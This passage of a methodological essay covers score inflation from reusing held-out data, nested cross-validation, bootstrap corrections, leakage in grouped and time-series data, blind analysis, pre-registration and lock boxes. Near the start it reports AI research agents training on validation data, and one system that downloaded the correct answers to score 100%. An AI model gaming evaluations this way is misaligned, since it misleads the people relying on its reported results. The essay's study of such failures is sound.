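The number of independent held-out cases explains much of the difference between these results. Bertran and colleagues' agents had at least 5,000 validation cases in their ordinary runs, so chance moved a score by at most 0.7 points. Most real improvements were larger than that, and the agents mainly followed them. Aggarwal and colleagues' agent had only six independent cases, each a model. The 107 tasks did not make up for this, because the aim was to predict new models, and only more models would add independent evidence.

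The inflation also depends on how closely the search can fit the held-out cases. Bertran and colleagues' agents could choose a training recipe, but the model then had to learn from separate training data, so the agents had little control over which validation examples it got right. The random-guess attack and the search over task subsets controlled the final score much more directly.

An agent that can see the held-out labels can inflate its score almost without limit. Bertran and colleagues' agents trained on the validation examples when they could, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues found similar behaviour in a system that had not been told to cheat. That system beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks, but an audit found contaminated data or other unfair advantages behind five of those results. In one of the five, the agent had downloaded the correct answers and scored 100%.

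The experience with ImageNet therefore gives little reassurance about most of the medical and brain-imaging studies described earlier. A team with 60 patients that revises its model after every cross-validated score is in a situation much closer to the search over six models. Even if the team used the one-bit Ladder on all 60 patients, with the same limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the guaranteed margin would be 43 points.

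## Nested cross-validation

A team with 60 patients rarely has enough data for separate validation and test sets. Nested cross-validation lets the team tune and score on the same 60 patients without the usual inflation of scores, provided that a program makes every choice. Each time the program sets patients aside for scoring, it makes every choice again as part of training, using only the remaining patients.

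### The algorithm

Suppose a study has 200 patients, thousands of gene measurements for each, and 20 settings to compare. Each setting fixes the number of genes to keep and the penalty on large weights. With ten outer folds and five inner folds, the program does the following:

1. Deal the 200 patients into ten outer folds of 20 and set one fold aside.
2. Deal the other 180 patients into five inner folds of 36.
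3. Hold out one inner fold. Using only the remaining 144 patients, compute the scale of each feature, fill in missing values, rank the genes and train a model with one of the settings. Score it on the 36 held-out patients. Do this for all five inner folds and all 20 settings.
4. Average the five scores of each setting and keep the setting with the best average.
5. With that setting, redo the scaling, filling in, ranking and training on all 180 patients.
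6. Score the resulting model once on the 20 patients set aside at the start.
7. Repeat everything for the other nine outer folds, and average the ten scores.

The program doesn't use the 20 patients in an outer fold until it scores them, so their labels can't affect which setting it chooses.

After scoring these ten models, the analyst builds a separate final model by repeating the selection on all 200 patients. This means comparing the 20 settings by five-fold cross-validation, then using the best one to fit a single model to all the patients. The average of the ten outer scores estimates the final model's performance and, as with any cross-validation, is probably slightly too low.

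The inner loops take 10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000 fits, and the outer folds add 10 refits. Tuning and fitting the final model takes another 5 × 20 + 1 = 101. The total is 1,111 fits, eleven times as many as tuning without the outer loop that estimates performance.

### Varma and Simon's experiment

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, made the case for the outer loop by examining a common practice in gene research, trying many settings and reporting the lowest cross-validated error. For each experiment, they generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 20 samples from each of two classes and 6,000 artificial gene measurements per sample. In the null datasets, no gene differed between the classes, so every classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples.

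They tuned two kinds of classifier:

- Shrunken centroids computes the average gene profile of each class and gives a new sample the class with the nearer profile. Its hyperparameter pulls both profiles towards the overall average, so that genes with small differences drop out. Varma and Simon chose the value with the lowest error in ten-fold cross-validation.
- The support vector machine used the three genes that differed most between the classes. It had two hyperparameters, and they chose the pair with the lowest error in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single sample. They picked the three genes again in every fold, so only the tuning could bias the score.

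They then trained each winner on all 40 samples and measured its true error on 20,000 new ones. For the nested version, they left out one sample at a time, tuned on the other 39, and predicted the one left out. They tested nesting on the support vector machine only with data in which ten genes really differed. These are the average errors:

| Classifier and data | Lowest cross-validated error | Nested error | True error |
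|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids, null data | 37.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, null data | 41.7% | not tested | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, ten real genes | not reported | 35.3% | 32.0% |

On null data, tuning alone made the error look 12 points too low for one classifier and 8 points too low for the other. Single datasets could be much worse. The lowest error was under 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and in 22.2% for the support vector machine, so about one researcher in five could have reported an accuracy above 70% from random numbers. (The paper's abstract gives 38% for the support vector machine, but that doesn't fit its other result, that the error was more than 20 points too low in 25.3% of datasets.)

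Nested cross-validation removed the optimistic bias, but its error estimate was slightly too high. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the reason on null data, where more training data doesn't help. A more likely cause is that leaving out one sample always leaves 19 from its own class and 20 from the other, which biases the classifier slightly towards the wrong class. Larger folds with the same class mix as the whole dataset avoid this.

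They also argue that tuning biases the score of any classifier. If ten equally good settings have independent error estimates, each as likely to be too low as too high, the lowest estimate is too low 99.9% of the time.

### What the score describes

Like any cross-validated score, the nested score measures the accuracy of a way of building models, which here includes ranking the genes and comparing the settings. A nested accuracy of 71% therefore doesn't show that a model using a particular list of 12 genes is 71% accurate, since the ten outer models may have used ten different lists.

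The score is also a poor guide to whether the final model is better or worse than the procedure usually produces. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* that in ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, for given feature values, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. In that setting, the score would not show whether chance had produced an unusually accurate model.

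The chosen genes differ between folds because the training patients differ. Any two outer training portions share 160 of their 180 patients, but exchanging the other 20 can reorder the genes near the cutoff. Genes that rise and fall together can also replace one another with hardly any change in accuracy. When there is no signal, the choice is close to arbitrary. The selected penalty can vary too. In an example from *bioLeak* (2026), which describes an R package, the penalties for the same kind of model were 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003 in the three outer folds.

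The final gene list should come from the run on all 200 patients. Keeping only the genes that appear in all ten lists and scoring a model with them on the same folds would bring the leakage back. Each patient is in nine of the ten training portions, so the common list depends on every patient's label. Baygin and colleagues recommend treating how often each setting is chosen as a sign of how stable the selection is, not as evidence of performance.

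### Cost

The most common objection to nested cross-validation is the computing time. A thousand fits take little time for a logistic regression, but the number of fits grows quickly as the search gets larger. Baygin and colleagues give the example of five hyperparameters with four values each, which makes 1,024 settings and requires 51,210 fits before the final model. At five seconds a fit, that takes about three days.

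Trying 100 randomly chosen settings instead of all 1,024 reduces the count to 5,010 fits, or seven hours. Using three inner folds instead of five cuts this by 40% but makes the comparison noisier. An analyst can also use a search program that learns from earlier scores, but it must start over in every outer fold. Dropping weak settings because of their outer scores would save time too, but the scoring data would then influence the choice.

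For a neural network that takes days to train, Baygin and colleagues accept a single split into training, validation and test sets. The computing time that nested cross-validation requires is therefore most of a problem for slow models on small datasets, where a single small test set gives a very noisy score.

### Picking a model with plain cross-validation

In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue that an analyst who only wants to pick a good model can skip the outer loop. Six times for each of 115 public datasets, they split the data in half, chose among 12 types of classifier on one half by plain and by nested cross-validation, and measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half.

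The two methods chose the same model type 71% of the time when choosing among the three strongest (random forests, gradient boosting, and support vector machines with a curved boundary), compared with 33% for random picks. Among all 12 types, they agreed 62% of the time, compared with 8% for random picks. On the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 examples, agreement rose to 80% among the three strongest types and 71% among all 12.

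When the two choices disagreed, it seldom mattered. Wainer and Cawley found that the difference in accuracy between them was, on average, 0.4 points smaller than the usual error of a nested estimate on the same dataset. Choosing an algorithm still mattered, because an analyst who always used a random forest would have lost more accuracy than that error could explain.

This is good evidence about choosing, but Wainer and Cawley agree that the winner's plain score is biased upwards. They also limit their conclusion in two ways. All 12 types had between one and three hyperparameters, and Cawley and Talbot had earlier tested a classifier with a separate hyperparameter for every feature. That classifier had a lower plain cross-validated error than a simpler version, but under nested cross-validation the simpler version was significantly better on seven of 13 datasets and significantly worse on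 one.

The conclusion also doesn't apply when researchers want to show that one method beats another. Gradient boosting ranked first of the 12 types on plain scores but third on nested scores. It had one more hyperparameter than its two closest rivals, so tuning it gave more chances to fit noise.

Nested cross-validation scores can be inflated in the same way if the analyst uses them to choose a model. If she runs a separate nested cross-validation for each of 12 classifiers and reports the highest score, that score is biased upward because she selected it. To avoid this, she has to choose the classifier in the inner loop, along with the other settings.

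*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports almost no difference between nested and plain cross-validation for language-model probes that predict whether a statement is correct. The probes first compress the activations to a few dimensions. Nested cross-validation, with the number of dimensions chosen in the inner loop, gave an AUC of 0.905 for one model and 0.788 for another. Plain cross-validation gave 0.910 and 0.761.

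These small gaps are weak evidence that tuning did no harm. The plain version always used eight dimensions, so its score wasn't the best of several. The inner search covered the number of dimensions but not the layer. The second gap, where the plain score is lower, is about half the standard deviation between folds, so it doesn't show that plain cross-validation gives conservative scores.

### A cheaper correction

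An analyst can also remove most of the inflation without training more models. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, start from plain cross-validation, which already produces a held-out prediction for every patient under every setting. They store these in a table with one row per patient and one column per setting, and then do the following:

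1. Draw as many rows as there are patients, at random, allowing repeats. On average, about 63% of the patients appear at least once.
2. Find the setting with the best score on the drawn rows.
3. Score that setting on the patients who were not drawn.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times and average the scores.

Each round chooses a setting using some patients and measures its performance on others, as nesting does, but it reuses existing predictions. With ten folds and 20 settings, the method needs 201 fits, including the final model. Tsamardinos and colleagues' version of nesting, with nine inner folds, needs 2,011.

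They simulated datasets of 20 to 1,000 examples, with 50 to 2,000 settings to choose from. The winning setting's plain score overstated accuracy by up to 17 points, while the nested score was almost unbiased. Their correction gave scores 1.3 points lower than nesting on average and 3.4 points lower at worst, with 20 examples. Results on nine real datasets were similar. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster variant that draws whole folds instead of patients.

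The method's estimates are a point or two too cautious, but this is acceptable because it takes a tenth of the computing time. Its main limitation is that it repeats only the last step, picking the best column of the table. If the analyst ranked the genes on all the patients beforehand, every column already contains that leak. If a search program used early scores to decide which settings to try next, the list of columns also depends on all the patients.

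### Wide errors in small samples

Nesting removes a bias, but the score still depends on which patients happened to be in the study. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, combined brain-imaging data, simulations and a public competition to estimate how far a cross-validated accuracy typically strays from the truth:

| Examples | Typical margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
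| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

With 60 patients, a model that guesses between two equally likely classes has about a 5% chance of scoring above 60% and a 5% chance of scoring below 40%. A nested accuracy of 60% is therefore compatible with guessing. The median sample size across 642 brain-imaging studies was 89.

With 100 examples, chance variation in which cases are classified correctly would alone give a margin of error of ±7 points. The rest of the margin comes from differences between the trained models and correlations between examples. Repeating the procedure with new random folds reduces the uncertainty due to the split, but not the uncertainty due to the limited number of patients.

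The spread of the ten outer scores is not a safe guide to this error either, because the ten models share most of their training data. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features and computed the usual 90% intervals from cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times wider. (Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but its inner loops measure the uncertainty of the score and don't choose settings.)

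This objection also applies to plain cross-validation, which has the same uncertainty and inflates scores as well. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites evidence that nested scores vary more than plain ones, and that the inflation that nesting removes is worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds. So a small study should use nesting and report a wide margin of error.

### Steps outside the loop

The guarantee covers only what the program redoes inside each outer fold. If the analyst ranks genes on all the patients and then runs a flawless nested cross-validation on the survivors, the score can still be far too high, as with the noise features that reached 93.3% accuracy instead of 51.7%. Baygin and colleagues list some steps that are easier to overlook, such as:

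- deciding which noisy recordings to discard by a rule learned from the data;
- duplicating examples of the rarer class to balance the classes;
- adjusting the predicted probabilities;
- setting the cutoff above which a patient counts as ill.

If the analyst sets that cutoff by looking at the outer predictions, for instance, she has tuned on the scoring data.

A leak within the inner loop is less serious than one that reaches the outer test data. *RobustModelMaker* selects features on many random resamples of an outer training portion, keeps those selected often, and then tunes the hyperparameters on inner folds. The inner validation patients have already helped to choose the features, so the inner scores are too high and may favour a poor setting. The outer test patients played no part in these steps, so the final score is still a fair estimate of how the whole procedure performs, even if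 it chose a poor setting.

### Several records from one patient

Random folds can inflate the score when one person supplies several records, as in the depression study that put one-second pieces of each student's data in both the training and test sets. Nesting doesn't help if both loops split the records this way.

In *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist*, a neural network classified stretches of sleep EEG from 20 people. Its accuracy was 0.891 when stretches were assigned to folds at random and 0.827 when each person's data stayed in one fold, a difference of 0.064 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.115). The same type of network could also identify almost perfectly which person a stretch came from.

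Baygin and colleagues use a standard formula to show how little independent evidence a dataset contains when each person contributes several records. With N records, m per person and a correlation of ρ between records from the same person, the effective sample size is about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 600 EEG segments from 30 people and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is about 48.

The solution is to split the data by person instead of by record in both loops. If only the outer folds keep each person's records together, the held-out score is free of leakage, but the inner loop may choose settings that are good at recognising individuals. *The Confidence Manifold* has this weakness because only its outer folds keep groups together. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compares such designs and finds nested splits by person more reliable.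 Comparisons without nesting tended to favour larger models that had overfitted the validation data.

Which images should share a fold depends on what will be new when someone uses the model. If doctors will use it on new patients, both eyes of a patient belong in the same fold, but the eyes can be in different folds if the model will predict the state of one eye after a doctor has examined the other. Testing whether the model works at new hospitals requires leaving out whole hospitals, so data from three hospitals allow only three such tests, even with thousands of images.

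### Data in time order

Neighbouring days resemble each other, so random folds also fail when the task is to predict the future. *RainCheck* (2026) describes models that forecast rain at weather stations in Bangladesh. Under a random split, the training set contained about 80% of the other stations' records for the forecast day, so a model that received only the station and the date could learn that day's weather. A random forest with just those inputs had an AUC of 0.889. When the models trained on earlier years and forecast later ones, the best, which also used the previous week's rain, reached only 0.879.

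Overlapping windows cause a similar problem. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), cutting a series into short overlapping windows before splitting them into ten folds made the forecast error look 19% smaller in the worst case (1.68 instead of 2.09).

*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes three better ways to split the data. The analyst can keep the final period for testing, ideally a full year, keep whole days or weeks together in one fold, or retrain at regular intervals on all the data up to that point and test on the period that follows. The last is closest to how a forecaster works.

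Tuning must also train on earlier data and score on later data. With eight years of data, the program could set aside year 8 for the final test. To choose a setting, it would train on years 1 to 5 and score on year 6, then train on years 1 to 6 and score on year 7. It would then refit on years 1 to 7 with the chosen setting. If an outcome takes several days to unfold, the program should also drop training examples whose outcomes overlap the scoring period.

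A model that forecasts many series at once, such as sales of different products, may instead be tested on a product that was not in its training data. For this test, *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) keeps whole series out of both training and tuning.

Even without leakage, time-ordered scores can be lower because the early models train on less data. Roth therefore compares them with scores from random splits of the same sizes. In datasets where a column only looked like a date, the difference in AUC was 0.002, so ordinary random folds are adequate when the order of the examples carries no information.

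### Redesigning the analysis after each score

Nesting doesn't protect against adaptive reuse of the data. If an analyst changes her analysis after seeing each nested score, and the score rises from 61% to 70% over 20 versions, the 70% is the best of 20 scores and probably overstates performance on new data, even though each score came from a correct nested procedure.

Varoquaux shows how far trying many analyses can raise the best cross-validation score. The data were brain scans of one person looking at faces and places, with the labels swapped in every other session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. Almost 50 standard analyses, which differed in the classifier, the number of brain locations and the amount of smoothing, scored between 44% and 52% in cross-validation on all 12 sessions. With six sessions the highest score was 57%, and with four it was 71%. An analyst who kept only the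 best analysis would have reported that 71%. Part of the excess over 50% probably comes from the small, correlated sample itself, because the average over all the analyses also shifted between subsets of the sessions.

An analyst who can list the versions of her analysis before she sees any outer-loop score can add them to the inner loop as further settings, though this requires fitting more models. To test a version she thinks of after seeing those scores, she needs data from new patients.

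## Choices fixed in advance and test data opened once

Nested cross-validation protects a score only if a program can remake every choice in every fold. An analyst who has seen a plot of all the patients can't remake her choices as if she hadn't. Researchers can instead keep the noise in the scoring data out of a choice by making it before they see those data or by making it from different data. Either way, the information usage is zero, and so is the average inflation, even if the choice is a bad one.

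A researcher who fixes her choices in advance has to fix the features themselves, or a rule for selecting them that never uses the labels of the data used for scoring. Suppose she decides in January to keep the 50 genes most strongly linked to the diagnosis across all the patients, and applies this rule in June. The scoring patients' labels still affect which 50 genes she keeps, so the score is as inflated as if she had thought of the rule in June.

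### Windows and features from earlier studies

An EEG researcher can copy her time window from a published experiment, and a cancer researcher can copy a list of genes. This works if the earlier study used different people and the researcher chooses which study to follow before she opens her own data. Published studies often use different windows for the same response, so if she looked at her data first, she could pick the window that fit it best.

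The drawback is that the effect may occur at a different time in the new experiment. Suppose a response lasted from 300 to 500 milliseconds in the earlier experiment and starts 100 milliseconds later in the new one. The old window covers only half of it, so the measured effect is half as large, and the researcher needs four times as many participants to detect it as reliably. With a shift of 200 milliseconds, like the one Bowman and colleagues found between two nearly identical experiments, the window would miss the response entirely. Her score would still be a fair estimate of how well a model with that window performs, but the model would be worse than it could have been.

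Schutte, Deschamps and colleagues faced this trade-off in a drug study, *Dopaminergic and noradrenergic manipulation of anticipatory reward and probability event-related potentials* (2020). In three sessions, 23 healthy men took haloperidol (which blocks dopamine receptors), clonidine (which reduces the release of noradrenaline) or a placebo. They then watched for letters signalling that a target might follow. The reward money and the probability of a target varied between blocks. In an earlier experiment with the same task, the team had found two brain responses to reward and one to probability, so they began with the time windows and electrodes where those effects had been strongest.

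During peer review, they received a recommendation to locate the responses in the new data instead. They looked for the times and electrodes with the strongest effects of reward and probability, averaged over the three drug conditions. The two methods gave these windows:

| Response | From the earlier experiment | From the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Early response to reward | 199–280 ms, one electrode | 240–280 ms, same electrode |
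| Later response to reward | 363–526 ms, one electrode | 281–526 ms, average of four electrodes |
| Response to probability | 445–485 ms, one electrode | None found |

The later response to reward suggests that a fixed window can miss part of a response. The new window opens 82 milliseconds before the old one, so the old window leaves out a third of the new one. Some of that difference may be noise, because the new window's edges depend on chance patterns in these 23 men.

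The new method failed for probability because the effect under clonidine ran in the opposite direction to the other two conditions, so the effects cancelled in the average. Schutte and colleagues then went back to the earlier window and found that the effect of probability differed between the drugs (p = 0.017). The response itself had been pronounced in their earlier experiment but was not significant under placebo in this one (p = 0.346). They suggest that the all-male sample or the repeated sessions could explain this, but a response that had moved out of the window would give the same result.

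In the end, they averaged the two methods' results because neither method seemed clearly better. They made this choice after looking at the data and seeing that the results differed slightly. But they also published both sets of results separately, so readers can check how much this choice matters.

### Separate data to locate the effect

A researcher who expects the response to move can reserve some of her data for finding it. With 1,000 trials, she might use 100 to plot the responses coloured by label and try 20 windows, then score the best window on the other 900. Because 100 trials are noisy, she will sometimes pick the wrong window, which lowers the accuracy but doesn't inflate the score.

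Her final result has to exclude the 100 trials she used to choose the window. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes the same condition: a team may tune its analysis on early data but must omit those data if it wants to call the analysis fully blind. If the 20 windows are equally good and the classifier is guessing, the best window will score about 59% on the 100 trials, and including them raises the score on all 1,000 by about 0.9 points. That is more than half of the standard error (1.6 points), and she can avoid it by giving up a tenth of her data.

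Which data count as separate depends on the claim. If a classifier has to work on new people, the trials used to choose the time window should come from different people than the test trials. Two halves of one person's recording share the timing of that person's response, so a window chosen on the first half will suit the second half better than it suits another person's recording.

### Blind analysis

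Physicists often hide the answer instead of the data, so they can use all the data both to choose the analysis and to compute the result. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example from the 1930s, F. G. Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked a machinist to pick an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees, and measured the angle accurately only when the rest of the analysis was ready to publish.

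Physicists worry that an analyst who can see the result will stop looking for mistakes once it looks right. Roodman points to published measurements of the lifetimes of particles called B mesons. Agreement this close would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time. One would expect such agreement if teams kept working until they matched earlier results, though it doesn't show that any one measurement was wrong.

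In a precise measurement, software can hide the result by adding a secret number to it. The KTeV experiment, which studied the decay of particles called kaons, also multiplied the result by a secret factor of 1 or −1, so the team could see that a change to the analysis had moved the hidden result, but not whether the true result had gone up or down. In searches for rare events, physicists hide the region of the data where a signal would appear until they have fixed their selection rules and estimated the background. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) calls the discovery of the Higgs boson a classic case of this method.

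The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured how fast a muon's spin turns in a magnetic field, used two layers of secrecy. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) reports that physicists outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the data slightly off its nominal frequency. The *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) adds that each of five analysis teams used its own secret software offset, so no team could steer towards another's answer. The teams later switched to a common offset and compared results, which exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses. The teams corrected these problems before the clock's true frequency was revealed.

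Blinding also gives a team a way to handle a result that looks wrong. In *An improved direct limit on the muon electric dipole moment*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) searched the same experiment's data for a property that theory predicts to be far too small to detect. They added an artificial signal of unknown size to the data and planned to reveal the result in two stages, the first showing only whether the signal without this addition was more than three standard deviations from zero. It was, which triggered an internal review under a procedure they had agreed on beforehand. The review found that a slight misalignment of the detectors was producing a false signal. They developed a correction and fixed its size and sign while the data were still blinded. After they removed the blinding, the result was consistent with zero.

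The first stage gave the researchers one yes-or-no answer, which is at most 0.7 nats of information, so they couldn't keep adjusting the correction until the signal vanished. That answer still had a one-sided influence, because a mistake that hid a real signal would not have triggered a review.

*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes an unwritten rule that nobody changes anything after unblinding unless it would be stupid not to. Its example of an exception is a search for dark matter in which every candidate occurs at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month.

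In a predictive study, the analyst should not see the real labels while she is making her choices. A colleague can shuffle them and give her the scrambled dataset, which has the same distributions and missing values as the real one. She can use it to set rules for discarding bad recordings, decide how to fill in missing values and debug her code. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends that an independent "data guardian" do the scrambling, so that the researcher can't see the real data until she has recorded her analysis plan. Hosseini and colleagues suggest adding an artificial signal to some of the scrambled trials, so that she has something to tune towards. When her choices are final, the colleague restores the labels and she runs the analysis once on all the data.

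The method hides where the real effect lies and which model finds it best, so it can't help the researcher make choices that depend on either. Physicists have the same difficulty when they search for a new particle of unknown mass, because they don't know which region to hide.

### Pre-registration

Fixing a choice in advance protects the score even if nobody else knows about it. But readers can't tell whether a researcher fixed a window in advance or chose it after looking at a plot. She can show that she fixed it beforehand by pre-registering, which means depositing a dated plan before the analysis with a third party such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework.

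A full plan is hard to write for a predictive study, because tuning is part of the work. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, therefore split the registration in two:

1. Before any training, the researchers register the question, the label, the features, how they will split and transform the data, the score they will report, and the simpler models they will compare against. They may already have looked at each feature by itself, but not at how features relate to the label.
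2. After tuning and before testing, they register the final model with its hyperparameters and random seeds, any earlier contact with the test data, any secondary analyses, and every change to the first form.

The first form guards against choosing an easier question, which untouched test data can't prevent. In earlier work on social media posts, Hofman and others found that a model could predict whether a post would get at least ten reposts with nearly 100% accuracy, mostly because few posts do. When predicting the number of reposts, the model explained about 35% of the variation. Both scores can be fair, but a researcher who tries both tasks and publishes only the first score gives a misleading picture of how predictable reposts are.

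Hofman and colleagues tried the forms on six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Several had to be reminded to commit to one way of defining the label or filling in missing values. One planned to replace missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the registered plan. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described steps that would reuse the test data. So people can fill in a form without learning why they may open the test data only once, though a study of six students in short sessions can't show how common this misunderstanding is.

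A registration leaves no room for choice if two strangers who have only the plan and the data would arrive at the same number. Entries for an EEG study might look like this:

| Choice | Leaves room | Leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | The usual window for this response | Mean voltage from 300 to 500 ms at electrode Pz |
| Exclusions | Noisy trials | Any trial with a voltage beyond ±100 microvolts |
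| Missing values | Imputation | Median of the training fold |
| Features | The most informative ones | The 20 with the strongest correlation with the label in the training fold |
| Tuning | A tuned linear classifier | Penalty of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10, whichever has the best inner five-fold AUC; the largest wins a tie |
| Split | Cross-validation | Ten folds by participant, with the random seed |
| Score | Accuracy or AUC | AUC, averaged over the ten folds |

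The most exact plan is the analysis code itself, which the researcher can first test on mock data. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* recommends including both the code and the mock data in the preregistration.

The plan should also state what result would count as success. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) tested whether a training method gives neural networks an internal control that changes the scale of patterns in simulated fluid flow. Modgil had registered that at least four of five new networks must have this control. Three did, so Modgil reported that the data only partially supported the hypothesis. Without the registered threshold, Modgil could easily have described three out of five as a success.

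Preregistrations of studies that use language models need extra details. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls for the exact model version, the settings for generating text, the full prompts and the date of access, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register their prompts and a rule for choosing the model, then run the decisive test on the next model that fits the rule. Because that model didn't exist when they registered, they can't have adjusted their prompts to it.

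### Dates, enforcement and departures from the plan

A registration is useful only if readers can trust its date. Hofman and colleagues suggest that saving the forms in a code repository with a timestamp could be enough, but *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) shows a weakness of this approach. Its researchers published a digital fingerprint of their plan, so a reader can check that a copy is unaltered. However, they recorded when they froze the plan only in their private repository, and they acknowledge that no outside party can confirm it. A free public registry solves this problem.

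Nothing forces a researcher to follow the plan either. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes Hofman and colleagues' template as a social norm and reports an attempt to enforce the same norm with software. The attempt failed because the project never activated the check and because the software's detector for numerical claims found none in the paper's own manuscript.

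*Comparing dream to reality*, an assessment of early pre-registered studies, found that departures from the plan were common and that researchers often didn't mention them. Fourteen studies included unplanned analyses, and only three of those disclosed all of them. Seven used a different statistical model from the planned one, and four of those disclosed the change.

Departing from a registered plan does not bias the score if the researcher hasn't seen how the change affects the result. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, the analyst found and fixed an inconsistency in the registered plan while working on blinded data. After unblinding the data, the analyst found and corrected a typing error in the code for the stimulus types. The second correction is harder to defend because people look for errors more eagerly after an unwelcome result, but the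 error could be fixed in only one way.

When a researcher departs from her plan, a useful report includes the original plan, what she did instead and why, and whether she had seen any scores by then. It also includes the result of the original plan, if she can still run it. Modgil labels every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc, using post hoc for analyses chosen after seeing the results they concern.

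*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that pre-registration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid statistics. Following a faulty plan exactly gives a faulty result, and departing from a plan can improve the analysis. This is correct, and it also applies to held-out scores. A researcher can register a plan to rank genes on all the patients before splitting them, carry it out exactly, and report 93% accuracy on noise. The registration lets readers check when she made her choices, but they still have to judge whether the plan leaks test data into feature selection.

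### Setting up a lock box

A researcher who can't fix her choices in advance can keep some data locked away while she makes them. Hosseini and colleagues call this a lock box and recommend it when people do part of the tuning by hand. It works like this:

1. Before plotting anything, draw the lock box at random, with all the records of one person on the same side.
2. Give it to someone who isn't working on the analysis, or store it where neither the analysts nor their AI agents can read it.
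3. Use the remaining data freely for plots, tuning and cross-validation.
4. Freeze the code, settings and trained model, and run everything on invented data to catch crashes.
5. Have the keeper run the frozen code on the lock box once.
6. Publish the score next to the one from development, whatever it is.

Modgil enforced the restriction in software for two of three studies. The data-loading program opened a test set only when the frozen evaluation script requested it and the registration was unchanged. Modgil had also published fingerprints of the models to be scored, which prevented anyone from swapping them later.

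Modgil found that networks from the exploratory stage would have met one of the registered criteria on the sealed data, whereas newly trained networks did not. The lock box gives a fair score for a particular trained model, but to support a claim about a training method, the researcher also has to train new models.

Hosseini and colleagues say researchers should publish the score even if it is disappointing. A researcher may then try a new analysis, but she needs unused data for the final test, either newly collected or from a second lock box set aside at the start. Reshuffling the existing data into a new lock box doesn't work, because the new box would contain examples she has already used for tuning.

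Publishing only good scores would inflate the results again, even if every team opened its test data only once. Suppose many teams have models with a true accuracy of 70%, each tests its model once on 100 cases, and only teams that score at least 75% publish. The published scores will average about 77%.

### How large the lock box must be

For a model with true accuracy p and n independent cases, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, this gives:

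| Cases in the lock box | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | ±11 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±8 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |

Halving the sampling error in a test score takes four times as many cases. A smaller lock box is enough if the only question is whether the model beats guessing between two equally common labels. For an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% level, a model with 80% accuracy needs about 20 cases, one with 70% needs about 40, and one with 60% needs about 160. Weak models therefore need the largest lock boxes, but their developers are usually the most reluctant to give up training data.

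Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, studied how much data to keep for the final test, using four public datasets with more than 3,000 people in total. With small samples, keeping only 10% or 20% often left too few cases for a clear result. Keeping half usually gave clear results but worse models. They propose deciding when to stop developing the model during data collection. After every ten participants or so, a program retrains the model and estimates the chance that the people still to come would be enough to show that it works. Development stops when that chance falls to 80%. The rule uses only the development data, so it can't bias the final test.

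In Gallitto and colleagues' breast cancer data, the rule kept 79% of the cases for testing when there were 49 in total, and 8%, or 12 cases, when there were 150. Twelve cases are enough to show that a model with 94% accuracy beats guessing, but the standard error is about 7 percentage points. A team that wants to know how accurate the model is should use the margin of error to decide when to stop development, which Gallitto and colleagues mention as an option.

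### Data from another site or a later date

A lock box drawn at random from the same patients shows whether tuning inflated the score, but not whether the model works at another hospital, with other scanners and a different mix of patients. Testing the finished model on independently collected data, known as external validation, checks for both problems.

Gallitto and colleagues propose a strict form of this, using what they call a registered model. After development, the team publishes the complete model, including its weights and every preprocessing step, and only then collects the test data. The team doesn't have to plan development in advance, and readers don't have to trust its account of what it looked at, because the test data did not exist when the model became public.

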